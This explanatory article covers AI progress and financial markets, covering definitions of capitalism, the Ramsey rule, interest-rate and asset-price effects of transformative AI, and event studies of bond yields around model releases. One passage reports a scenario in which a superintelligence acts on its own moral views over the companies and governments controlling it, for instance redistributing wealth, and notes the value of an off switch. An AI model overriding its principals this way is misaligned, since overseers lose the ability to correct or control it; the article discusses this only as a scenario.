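# AI Progress, Financial Markets, and Whether an Aligned Superintelligence Would Make Capitalism Obsolete

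## What do capitalism, financial markets and aligned superintelligence mean here?

Capitalism is an economic system in which private owners hold most productive assets, prices guide what firms produce, and investors put up money in the hope of profit. Financial markets are the part of that system where people trade claims on future income, such as shares (slices of a firm's ownership) and bonds (loans that one lender can sell to another). Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) raises two linked questions. The first is how AI affects interest rates, share and land prices, and the business of banks and funds, now and over the next few years. The second is whether capitalism would become obsolete if there were an aligned superintelligence, meaning a machine that is far abler than people at nearly all mental work and has good aims. Some writers hold that such a machine would allocate resources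 itself, making prices, money and private property unnecessary. Others, economists among them, reply that markets would persist because of scarcity, disagreement and rivalry.

### The parts of capitalism

Capitalism has no generally accepted definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026) lists features that many scholars would accept: private owners hold productive assets, employers hire workers for money wages, people trade goods on markets, markets allocate resources, private parties make most investment decisions, and firms produce for profit. Each feature is very old on its own, so the list leaves open what distinguishes capitalism from earlier economies.

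The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism* gives a tighter definition, Marxist in origin, in which capitalism has three core features: most of the means of production (tools, workplaces, natural resources) are privately owned; people legally own their capacity to work, unlike slaves or serfs; and markets are the main way to allocate inputs and outputs and determine how much of the surplus society consumes or invests. Capitalism typically also involves a class division between capitalists and workers, and production aimed more at accumulating capital than at meeting needs.

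The features that typically make up capitalism do not always occur together. A village where farmers, weavers and smiths each own their land and tools and sell what they make has private property and markets but hardly any wage labour, and so no division between capitalists and workers. The modern counterpart is a property-owning democracy, in which individuals or groups of workers own the firms. Philosophers dispute whether an advanced economy could reach such an arrangement and keep it stable.

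Markets can also exist without private capital. Under market socialism, society controls most of the means of production, but firms still sell to customers at market prices. One model, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the philosopher David Schweickart's "Economic Democracy". Workers run their firms by vote and compete for customers, while the public owns the buildings and machines and public banks decide which new ventures to fund. State ownership alone would not make an economy socialist in this sense. If the state controls production but the people engaged in economic life do not control the state, the system is usually called statism. For the same reason, an economy controlled by an AI that voters could not overrule would not be socialist, even if the AI had abolished all private fortunes.

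When defining capitalism for a discussion of AI, the most important question is whether it requires wage labour or only private property. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes, and then doubts, a forecast in which AI does all labour, including founding businesses, while existing fortunes survive and all grow at the same rate. Nobody would work for a living, and people's relative wealth would stay fixed. Karl Marx defined capital by the relation between owners and wage workers, so by his definition this society would no longer be capitalist. Under a looser definition, which requires only private productive assets, prices that guide economic decisions and profit-seeking investors, it would be an extreme form of capitalism. The looser definition is better for judging predictions about AI because it leaves open whether capitalism would survive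 the end of wage labour.

Theorists have also disagreed about which part of capitalism drives the rest, which affects what a machine would have to replace. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter put the entrepreneur at the centre, who takes risks in combining capital, labour and technology in new ways. An AI that founded better businesses than people can would replace the entrepreneur but leave ownership unchanged. Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman put free markets and private property at the centre, with order arising from exchange rather than design. To replace that order, a machine would also have to do what prices do. Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that states had created capitalism by turning land, labour and money into things for sale, though none of them was originally produced to be sold. If he was right, politics could undo capitalism without new technology.

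### What financial institutions do

Banks, insurers, pension funds and stock exchanges do several jobs. One is to pool savings. A bank can gather a few hundred pounds from each of a thousand households and lend a bakery the money for a second shop, which no single saver could have financed. Another is to move resources through time. A 30-year-old couple with a mortgage can live in a house now and pay for it from their wages over the next twenty-five years, and the interest is what they pay to have it early.

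Insurance spreads risk. Suppose that one house in a thousand burns down each year and that rebuilding costs £300,000. Ten thousand households paying £300 each raise £3 million, enough for the ten fires they should expect, and no family faces ruin. (A real insurer would charge somewhat more, to cover its costs and the bad years.)

Prices on financial and commodity markets also reveal information. When frost damages the coffee crop in Brazil, traders bid up the price of coffee for later delivery, and a café owner in Leeds who hasn't heard about the frost has a reason to buy less or charge more. Finance also disciplines managers, who spend other people's money. If the head of a supermarket chain keeps opening shops that lose money, shareholders sell and the share price drops. Shareholders can then vote the manager out or accept a rival's offer for the firm.

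The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tradition, following the British economist John Maynard Keynes, in which banks create money when they extend credit, so investment need not wait for anyone to save first. Money is also a store of value, so when the future looks uncertain, its owners may hoard cash or speculate in assets close to cash instead of investing in factories. Keynes thought that owners of capital generally prefer to stay liquid, and that this preference holds an economy below full employment. Finance can therefore do its jobs badly for long stretches, so a list of what it does at its best is not enough to justify keeping it.

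Most of these functions address problems that would exist even without banks. Any agent with a future has to decide how much of its resources to use now and how much to invest, and any agent that cannot foresee everything has to keep some in reserve. Bond markets and insurance policies are two human ways of handling these problems. Disciplining managers is an exception, because it is needed only where the people who own resources and the people who run them want different things. A single agent that did both would not need shareholder votes.

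### Superintelligence, and whose aims it has

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, uses nearly the same words to describe what many people in AI and AI safety expect within a few years. The definition covers only cognitive ability, so a superintelligence would not necessarily have unlimited energy, land or copper. A related term, transformative AI, is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. It means AI that changes economic growth at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which a system could do while still being worse than the best humans at many tasks.

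An AI system is aligned when it has the aims that its designers, or humanity, would want it to have. Designers and humanity may want different things, so it matters whose judgment the system follows. Astral Codex Ten considers three possibilities for a superintelligence: the company that built it, a government, or the machine itself, acting on its own moral views. The author foresees a benevolent end to ordinary property relations only in the third case. The machines might level out inequalities at once, or they might let the rich enjoy their relative status for a generation or two so that they do not feel robbed. The author is not optimistic that this case will come about, because companies and governments each have an interest in making the AI obey them. Even a selfless developer might hesitate to let an AI act on its own moral views, because nobody can be sure how well aligned it is, and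 an off switch would be useful if it tried something dangerous.

We therefore can't infer much about capitalism from the word "aligned" until we know whom the system is aligned with. A machine that served a company's shareholders would presumably protect their shares. One that obeyed an elected government would preserve as much private property as the law did, and a wealth tax could reduce that a great deal. Much may depend on a line or two of instructions about whom the system should obey when its masters disagree. The essay's author suggests that the White House could send AI companies a polite letter asking them to put the government ahead of themselves in those instructions, which would be easy to agree to now and could matter enormously later.

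The number of powerful decision-makers is a separate matter from whose aims they have. A singleton is a single decision-maker, here a superintelligence, that no rival can check. It could consist of a million copies if they shared one set of aims and one plan. In a multipolar outcome, two or more powerful AI systems or their owners coexist and none controls the others. Astral Codex Ten sketches two routes to a multipolar outcome, a stalemate among several large AI companies and a spread of open-source systems across many smaller institutions. In both scenarios, no faction could assemble enough power to overthrow the government, so normal democratic rules would still apply.

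The distinction changes what good aims can achieve. Predicting what a singleton would do requires knowing its aims and abilities. With many systems, it also requires knowing how they deal with each other. Each system could be perfectly aligned with its own owner while the owners want incompatible things. They would then have to trade, bargain, vote or fight.

### Three questions that people run together

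Whether markets will persist is a forecasting question, and the evidence for it lies in history, law and the distribution of power. Whether an aligned superintelligence would need them is a technical question about information and computation, because it depends on whether there is any way other than trade to find out what people want and what it costs to provide. Whether people ought to keep markets is a moral and political question, and facts about efficiency are only part of the answer.

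Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. A planner, here, is any single agent that decides what an economy produces and who gets it, without needing market prices. Owners with enough political power could keep markets running for centuries after a planner had made them unnecessary. A government could also abolish markets while its machines still needed them, and accept the shortages. The claim that an aligned superintelligence would make the economy obsolete primarily answers the technical question. Predicting from it that asset prices will fall requires further premises about who controls the superintelligence and when investors come to expect it.

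The older argument over capitalism has the same layers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, socialists typically charge capitalism with exploitation, domination, alienation and inefficiency. A planner that outperformed markets would support the charge of inefficiency but leave the other three largely unaffected. The charge of domination, that workers live subject to someone else's will, might apply more strongly to the planner than to any employer. Defenders of capitalism often appeal to freedom from interference, an argument that higher output would not refute either. The philosopher G. A. Cohen instead replied that property rights also interfere with people, since the law will stop anyone who tries to use a machine or take a loaf that belongs to somebody else.

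### How near forecasters put it

Some forecasters sharply shortened their AI timelines in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz gives automated AI researchers somewhat less than even odds of arriving in 2027 (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). Todd found that superforecasters, and to a lesser degree AI experts, had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Tadepalli objects that the main new evidence, a report by the evaluator METR on the AI company Anthropic, concerns the automation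 of AI research and not the step from there to mastery of everything else (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). That step matters most for economics, because running an economy takes a great deal of knowledge that AI research does not supply.

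## How would AI progress change interest rates and the prices of assets?

The real interest rate is the return on lending after subtracting expected inflation. Most asset prices depend on it, because it determines how much a pound due in thirty years is worth today. AI could change the rate by changing how much households want to save and how much firms want to borrow.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually start from the Ramsey rule, which links the real interest rate to how fast people expect to get richer. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to spend £1 now or lend it for a year at the real rate r. She is impatient, so she marks down next year's pound by a rate ρ. There may also be a yearly probability δ that humanity dies out before anyone can spend the pound. If she expects to be richer next year, an extra pound will also matter less to her then.

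How much less depends on her aversion to unequal consumption over time, γ. When her consumption rises by 1%, the value she puts on an extra pound falls by about γ%. If γ is 1, doubling her consumption halves the value of an extra pound. If γ is 2, doubling it cuts the value to a quarter. With consumption growing at rate g, lending the pound leaves her neither better nor worse off when

e^(r − ρ − δ − γg) = 1,

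which holds only if

r = ρ + δ + γg.

The real interest rate equals impatience, plus the yearly risk of extinction, plus aversion to uneven consumption over time multiplied by consumption growth. If the market rate were below this level, people would try to borrow and spend more now. They cannot all borrow at once, so the rate would rise until they no longer wanted to borrow more.

Expecting fast growth and expecting extinction both raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they will be much richer or dead. Expecting a disaster that leaves survivors poorer than people are today would lower rates, because an extra pound would be worth more to the survivors and so people would save more.

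### What a higher rate does to bonds and shares

With impatience of 1%, aversion of 1 and no extinction risk, the real rate is 3% if people expect growth of 2% a year, and it rises to 11% if they come to expect 10%. A zero-coupon bond makes a single payment at the end of its life. With continuous compounding, one that pays £100 in thirty years is worth £40.66 at a rate of 3% and £3.69 at 11%, so the rise in the rate cuts its price by about 91%. A one-year bond would lose only about 8%.

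For shares in the whole economy, a simple formula is price = dividend / (rate − growth), where dividends grow as fast as the economy. Faster growth raises future dividends, but it also raises the rate at which investors discount them. With aversion of 1, the two effects cancel: the gap between rate and growth is one percentage point both before and after, and the price does not move. With aversion of 2, the rate goes from 5% to 21% and the gap from 3 points to 11, so the price falls by about 73%. With aversion below 1 the gap would shrink and shares would rise. (Below about 0.9, the rate would fall short of 10% growth, and the formula would give no finite price.)

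| Expected growth | Yearly extinction risk | Aversion | Real rate | Price of £100 due in 30 years | Price of shares paying £1 a year now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 1 | 3% | £40.66 | £100 |
| 10% | 0% | 1 | 11% | £3.69 | £100 |
| 2% | 8% | 1 | 11% | £3.69 | £11.11 |
| 2% | 0% | 2 | 5% | £22.31 | £33.33 |
| 10% | 0% | 2 | 21% | £0.18 | £9.09 |

An extinction risk of 8% a year has the same effect on the bond as the growth boom, but it cuts share prices by 89% because it doesn't raise dividends. A rise in share prices is therefore hard to interpret as a forecast about AI, while a very large rise in long-term real rates would be easier.

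These figures assume that everyone is certain about future growth, and uncertainty makes a large difference. Suppose growth will jump to 10% in ten years. With aversion of 1, the thirty-year rate is then 8.3%, the average of ten years at 3% and twenty at 11%. But if investors give the jump only a 10% chance, the thirty-year rate is about 3.3%, barely above the original 3%. At even odds it is about 4.7%. The rate rises less than proportionally with the chance of a jump because a bond's price is an average over possible futures, and the futures in which the bond is still valuable contribute most of that average. Moderate long-term rates are therefore compatible with a substantial minority chance of an AI boom.

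### Reading AI forecasts from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used this reasoning to ask when investors expect transformative AI. They define AI as aligned if it makes world output grow by more than 30% a year, and as unaligned if it causes human extinction. The first definition does not specify whose aims the AI serves or who gets the extra output. With impatience of 1% and aversion of 1, growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%, far above any in modern experience. The paper shows that similar results hold in models where people cannot borrow freely and in models with overlapping generations.

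Earlier studies often found only a weak link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues argue that this is partly because researchers had to guess what inflation people expected. They instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are close to real interest rates. They also built a larger sample by subtracting professional forecasters' ten-year inflation forecasts, which cover 89 countries, from ordinary bond yields. In both samples, they tried to remove the effect of government default risk.

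They then compared ten-year real rates with growth forecasts for the same period. In the inflation-linked sample, one extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate 0.60 to 0.65 points higher. In the larger, noisier sample, the figure was 0.19 points. They put more trust in comparisons of changes over time, which gave estimates from 0.2 to 1, with an average of 0.53.

If the average held for a jump in growth from 2% to 10%, the real rate would rise by about 4 points instead of 8, and the thirty-year bond would lose about 72% of its price. But the evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. The regressions exclude cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between consecutive surveys, so a jump of 8 points is far outside the data. Expected growth also explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in the real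 rate.

Growth forecasts and interest rates could also move together because something else, such as a change in the age of the population, affects both. The 2023 version of the paper described a test, still in progress, using news about patents, which should shift growth expectations for reasons unrelated to interest rates. The abstract of the December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, states that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates.

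For the effect of extinction risk, the paper had to rely on studies of how individuals behave when their own life expectancy changes. When a new AIDS therapy became available in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, people who had been too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in farming after researchers corrected them. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings fit the theory, though a genetic test is more vivid and certain than a forecast about AI. Nuclear war is the closer parallel, and the paper's summary of surveys about it shows mixed results.

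In the January 2023 forum post that first set out the argument, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They said that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. By March 2026, when Halperin recorded the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the US 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range. He concluded that markets were not predicting 30% growth soon "with any strong degree of confidence". He also accepted that it was hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth instead of 2% or 3%. His claim is narrower than the one in the 2023 post, and the probability example above suggests that it is also safer.

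### Why rates might not rise

We can infer AI timelines from interest rates only if investors who foresee transformative AI can move the bond market. Such an investor could sell long bonds short, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back after the price drops. In the first example above, this would earn about £91 for every £100 of bonds sold. But the short seller profits only when other investors change their minds. Until then, the short seller has to pay the bonds' interest to their owner and may have to put up more collateral. If other investors change their minds only when extinction is close, the short seller will have little time to spend the profit. Pension funds and insurers also buy long bonds to match their promises to retirees, whatever they think about AI.

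Chow and colleagues have a partial reply, which is that rates will move even if households foresee nothing, as long as investors in financial markets look ahead. But those investors need enough money to move rates. Halperin observes that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars because they expect rapid AI progress, while the market for US government bonds is worth tens of trillions.

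Precautionary saving is a different objection, which applies even if markets are perfectly informed. People who are unsure about their future income save more in case it turns out badly. With a lognormal distribution, a common way to model this uncertainty, the Ramsey rule subtracts half of aversion squared times the variance of growth. With aversion of 2 and expected growth of 10%, the rate without uncertainty is 21%. If growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rate falls by 8 points to 13%. A technology that might make people rich or might cost them their jobs could therefore raise average growth and still lower the rate.

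PIMCO, a large bond manager, argues that AI could increase demand for safe assets and lower real rates over the medium term, even while raising long-run growth. "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The natural rate of interest, or r*, is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. US estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but in three-day windows around AI news, four market-based estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. Precautionary saving would explain the fall, but so would disappointment, if investors had expected even better models. Christensen and Rudebusch also warn that expectations about AI may shift gradually, through rumours and company earnings calls, instead of on release days.

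Average growth may also be the wrong number to put into the rule. An owner of AI companies might expect her consumption to grow by 30% a year, while a worker expects his to shrink by 5%. With impatience of 1% and aversion of 1, she would borrow at any rate below 31%, and he would lend at any rate above −4%. The market rate would be somewhere between the two, depending on how much each can lend or borrow. If the owners already have all the money they want to spend, or cannot borrow against future profits, the workers' desire to save could set the rate.

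Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca show how much depends on such details. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people expect AI to replace their labour and rush to save beforehand, because those who own more will get more of what the AI later earns. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%. The Breakdown's newsletter *AI could send interest rates higher* compares this with a second Maresca paper, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the risk-free rate falls to near zero, because workers who cannot buy risky assets save heavily in safe ones to protect their future spending. Maresca says the two papers mark out the range of theoretical possibilities.

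The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, found a similar split in 2026. It modelled four scenarios, and the natural rate rose in the two where AI permanently raised growth. In another, which it calls a demand bottleneck, automation takes income from workers who would have spent it. Firms then have too few customers to justify further automation, and the rate rises at first but ends up below where it began. Halperin is sceptical of scenarios in which spending collapses, because whatever a firm produces is also somebody's income. This rebuts the claim that total income must collapse, but if the income goes to owners who prefer to save it, the interest rate may still have to fall a long way before anyone wants to borrow that much.

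Growth may also fail to make an extra pound less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only brought more of the same goods, people would soon have little use for extra money, but new goods might prevent this. A family that expects a drug against ageing to go on sale in 2045 has a good reason to save for it, however rich it expects to be. Chow and colleagues concede that if new goods kept the value of extra money high enough, even very fast growth would not change the interest rate. The same would be true if people cared only about how their consumption compared with their neighbours'. Neither point changes the effect of extinction risk, so the prospect of misaligned AI would still raise rates.

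Some people doubt even that, because someone who thinks humanity may soon die out can still plan for the case in which it survives, the only case in which the plan will matter. The Ramsey rule already allows for this. A saver facing an 8% yearly risk of extinction still plans for the future, but she requires about 8 percentage points more interest before she will give up spending today. It is less clear whether real people respond to such a risk so smoothly.

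### Borrowing to build data centres

Interest rates also depend on how much firms want to invest. Training and running AI requires huge data centres, and the BIS expects the five largest hyperscalers (companies such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) to spend over a trillion dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined. Some can't cover this from their earnings, so they are issuing debt. Halperin thinks this demand for capital is probably already pushing up rates.

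The Ramsey rule describes a fall in the supply of savings, which can happen before any construction begins. Building data centres raises the demand for savings, even if the investment turns out to be a mistake. Both raise interest rates, but total investment shrinks when households save less and grows when firms want to borrow more. If data-centre construction were the main force, we should see interest rates rise together with investment's share of output.

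The US figures do not clearly show that. Economists at the Minneapolis Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, point out that data centres also raise construction costs and may draw money away from housing. One of them, Alisdair McKay, says total investment has not risen as expected. His colleague Cristina Arellano adds that technology makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption. If the natural rate follows consumption growth, an investment-led boom puts less pressure on it.

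The two channels can also work together. In a February 2026 speech that Christensen and Rudebusch quote, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said he expected AI to increase business investment and reduce household saving, because people would anticipate higher wages. He had modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate the year before. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an AI boom as a rise in the demand for capital. The boom raises all returns, most of all the return on AI equipment, and moves investment out of other equipment. In that model, AI's effect on output fades over time.

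How long AI would keep the natural interest rate higher depends on how it affects growth. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, distinguishes a one-time increase in what the economy can produce from a lasting increase in how fast it grows. If AI made every office 20% more productive and then stopped improving, the natural rate would rise while firms re-equipped and then return to normal. It would stay higher only if the economy kept growing faster.

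Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, and Stephen Miran, while a governor there, have argued the opposite. They expect AI to cut production costs and increase what the economy can supply, which would let the central bank keep rates lower without causing inflation. That depends largely on whether supply grows before spending does. Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed told reporters in May 2026 that people might start spending before the gains arrive, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). The economy could then overheat, and the central bank would need higher rates to keep inflation from returning. Warsh and Miran could be right about a period when AI has already raised output and spending has not caught up, but their argument applies less to thirty-year rates, which depend more on saving and investment than on the central bank's next few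 decisions.

### Buying AI shares as insurance

People who fear that AI will take their wages can buy shares in AI companies. If that happens, the shares should pay out when the money is most needed. They work like fire insurance, which people buy even though they expect to get back less than they pay in. This demand raises the price of AI shares and lowers their expected return.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a small chance each year of a sudden AI breakthrough that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it, so the investor's own consumption falls by a quarter. AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the breakthrough and 32% after it, so their dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends rise to 1.2 times theirs. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and the tests, and AI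 agents wrote most of the paper.

Risk aversion in the model is 4, so an investor whose consumption has fallen by a quarter values an extra pound about 3.2 times as much as before. Suppose an AI share will pay £100 in a year if nothing happens and £320 if the breakthrough comes, which has a 1% chance. The average payout is £102.20. Leaving aside impatience and ordinary growth, an investor whose consumption would fall by a quarter in a breakthrough would pay about £109 for the share, and so would lose money on average. The same investor would pay about £102 for a safe bond that pays £100. This is precautionary saving again, and it lowers the safe interest rate.

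The effect builds up over many years. In Chen's model, with a breakthrough chance of 0.5% a year and no extinction risk, AI shares trade at 15.5 times dividends and other shares at 11.1 times. With a 1% chance, the figures are 26.5 and 13.3, a ratio of two to one. Extinction risk narrows the gap because nobody would be left to receive dividends. If a fifth of breakthroughs ended in extinction, the ratio would fall to 1.7.

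The investors in the model cannot insure themselves fully, because much of the gain from AI goes to founders' stakes, private companies and firms that do not exist yet. If everyone could invest in those too, most of the extra price would disappear. Government payments to people who lost out would also reduce the extra price, because people would have less to insure against.

It is hard to tell how much of the price of AI shares comes from this motive. Chen points out that the technology-heavy NASDAQ has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but that faster earnings growth explains part of the difference. Investors who simply expected large AI profits would also bid up these shares. The results also depend on who sets share prices. A typist whose job is at risk may own no shares, while a wealthy fund owner may gain from AI and need no insurance against it. The argument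 works best for well-paid professionals who have savings to invest and could lose their salaries to AI.

### Bonds, shares, land and gold

Long-term inflation-linked bonds lose value if people expect fast, widely shared growth, or extinction, or if firms compete hard for capital. They gain value if precautionary saving outweighs these effects, or if workers who expect to lose their wages seek safe investments. Short-term bonds move the same way but much less, because their owners are soon repaid and can lend again at the new rate. The value of ordinary bonds also depends on inflation. If AI made goods cheaper than investors had expected, each fixed payment would buy more, which could partly offset a rise in real rates. A growth boom would also raise tax revenue, so investors might worry less about public debt.

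For AI shares to rise, shareholders have to survive and the companies have to keep the profits. Competition could pass the gains to customers instead. Chow and colleagues add that a government might nationalise a company with such important technology, or that the company might have promised in advance to give its windfall away. The winner also has to be publicly traded. *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* gives the example of OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares when the essay appeared. Even then, profits must grow enough to outweigh the higher rate at which investors discount them, unless investors keep the price up by buying the shares as insurance.

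The 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues misstates the sign of that last effect. It states that faster growth lowers average share prices when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (1 divided by aversion) is greater than one, but this happens when the elasticity is less than one. In the paper's own example, the elasticity is 0.1, which corresponds to aversion of 10, and shares would fall steeply.

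The value of other shares depends on whether AI replaces what a company sells or increases demand for it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) expects companies to lose value if AI could do their work, particularly if their main asset is a well-trained workforce, and expects assets that complement AI to gain. By this reasoning, a translation agency would lose value and a maker of electrical transformers would gain. Higher interest rates can also sharply reduce a company's value, even if it faces no new competitor. If its dividends kept growing at 2% while the real rate rose from 3% to 11%, its shares would fall by 89%. A company with a large wage bill might instead gain if AI cut its costs and competition did not force it to cut prices by as much.

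The formula for share prices also applies to land, with rent in place of dividends. If AI can replace workers but not land, land becomes the scarce input and rents may rise sharply. But if rents only keep pace with the economy, the price of land stays the same at an aversion of 1 and falls at an aversion of 2. For the price to rise at an aversion of 1, rents have to grow faster than the economy. That is plausible for a site beside a large power station, but less so for an office block whose tenants have replaced their staff with software. Land prices would also rise if precautionary saving lowered the real interest rate while rents held steady.

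Gold pays no rent or dividends, so its price today depends on what buyers are expected to pay for it later. It resembles a zero-coupon bond with an unknown final payment. If people expected gold to buy the same amount in thirty years as they had expected before, a rise in the real rate from 3% to 11% would cut its price by 91%, just as for the bond. But people might spend more on gold as they got richer. If its expected future price rose in line with the bigger economy, the increase would exactly offset the higher rate at aversion of 1. Gold would do better still if people came to distrust governments or currencies, or if they feared a disaster that some of them would survive. It would do worse if AI made gold cheaper to find and mine, and therefore less scarce.

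## Have financial markets begun to price in transformative AI?

In theory, AI could push interest rates up or down, so economists have turned to market data. One method is the event study, in which researchers pick dates when news arrived, measure how prices moved around each one, and average the results. Unrelated events also move prices on those dates, but their effects should roughly cancel out over enough dates.

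### Bond yields around AI model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) applied this method to US government bonds. A share price can rise just because investors expect one company to earn more, but a government bond pays the same whatever happens to AI companies. If its price moves on AI news, investors have probably changed their minds about something broader, such as how rich they will be when the bond pays out.

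The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi tracked the yields on ordinary Treasury bonds with maturities of one to thirty years and on inflation-linked ones with maturities of two to twenty years. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it to maturity, and it falls when the bond's price rises.

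Yields fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. (MIT Sloan, summarising an earlier version, wrongly reported that bond prices fell. Bond prices rise when yields fall.) The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had seen the models early. METR, for instance, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

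Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this could be luck by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and repeating the calculation. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a date, random dates would give a result this extreme about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance.

They then sorted the releases into good and bad news about AI progress using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast when a general AI system will arrive. The median forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 good-news releases. A fall that large would occur around random dates less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. Dropping any single release changed the result little, but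 dropping certain sets of two or three made it statistically insignificant.

Faster AI progress therefore coincided with lower long-term yields, although the Ramsey rule predicts higher yields if investors expect AI to make them richer. In a simple model of this kind, a lower yield means investors expect slower growth or see less chance of a future in which money is useless because everyone is dead or already has everything they want. With aversion of 2, the average release would have cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of such a future by 0.098 percentage points.

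Those numbers are hard to believe when added up. Over 30 releases, either expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of a rich country's usual growth, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points. That chance must then have started at 2.93% or more, and at that rate the chance over thirty years would be at least 59%. Andrews and Farboodi accept that the estimates may seem surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

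Other mechanisms could lower yields without lower growth. In Maresca's model, the buyers of safe bonds are the people who lose from AI. The economist Ricardo Caballero points instead to wealthy households, which save a larger share of their gains and have to invest those savings. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth may also lower yields by improving the government's finances and making its debt safer. If so, insurance against a US default should get cheaper around good releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found that its price mostly did not move.

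None of these accounts explains why yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Those releases may not have been bad news. By autumn 2023 Metaculus users already put the chance of human-level AI arriving before 2040 above 95%, and no release in the sample lowered that forecast by much.

A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), suggests the pattern is less general. It added releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Long-term yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the median open release, and the total effect of open and closed releases together was hard to distinguish from zero. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results stay similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open, so much may depend on which releases count as major.

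Share prices give little support to the idea that the releases greatly changed what investors expect of AI. Nvidia sells chips to several of the leading labs, so its shares would be an obvious place to see such a change, but neither they nor the S&P 500 moved consistently around the releases. The bond results are reasonable evidence that investors respond to news about closed models, but much weaker evidence about what investors expect those models to do.

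Company spending is also evidence of expectations. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology firms invested in 2025, which forecasters expect to roughly double in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In a model with rare productivity booms, spending on this scale implies high expected growth, with wide uncertainty. But the spending reflects the beliefs of a few managers, and a manager who fears losing to a rival may invest even when a profit is unlikely.

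### The rise in yields during 2026

The releases in the main event study end in December 2025. Long-term yields rose substantially during 2026. Robertson (2026) reported for Reuters, in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, that by mid-August the US 30-year real yield was around 3%, near an 18-year high, and the ten-year real yields of Britain and Germany were around their highest in more than a decade. At the start of October, the US nominal ten-year yield hit 5.34%, its highest since 2002, and the nominal 30-year yield hit 5.69%, a 24-year high. By 15 October they had slipped to 5.10% and 5.43%. In early November, long-term yields were still above their levels from before the 2008 financial crisis.

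The five-year Treasury yield rose by 0.72 percentage points in the month to 25 September, and 0.66 of that came from the real yield (Phillips, 2026, *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*). Higher expected inflation therefore explains little of the rise, even though a war with Iran had raised oil prices by about 73% over the year. Phillips describes the increase in real yields as a sign of stronger expected growth, but heavy borrowing and expected increases in central bank rates also raise real yields.

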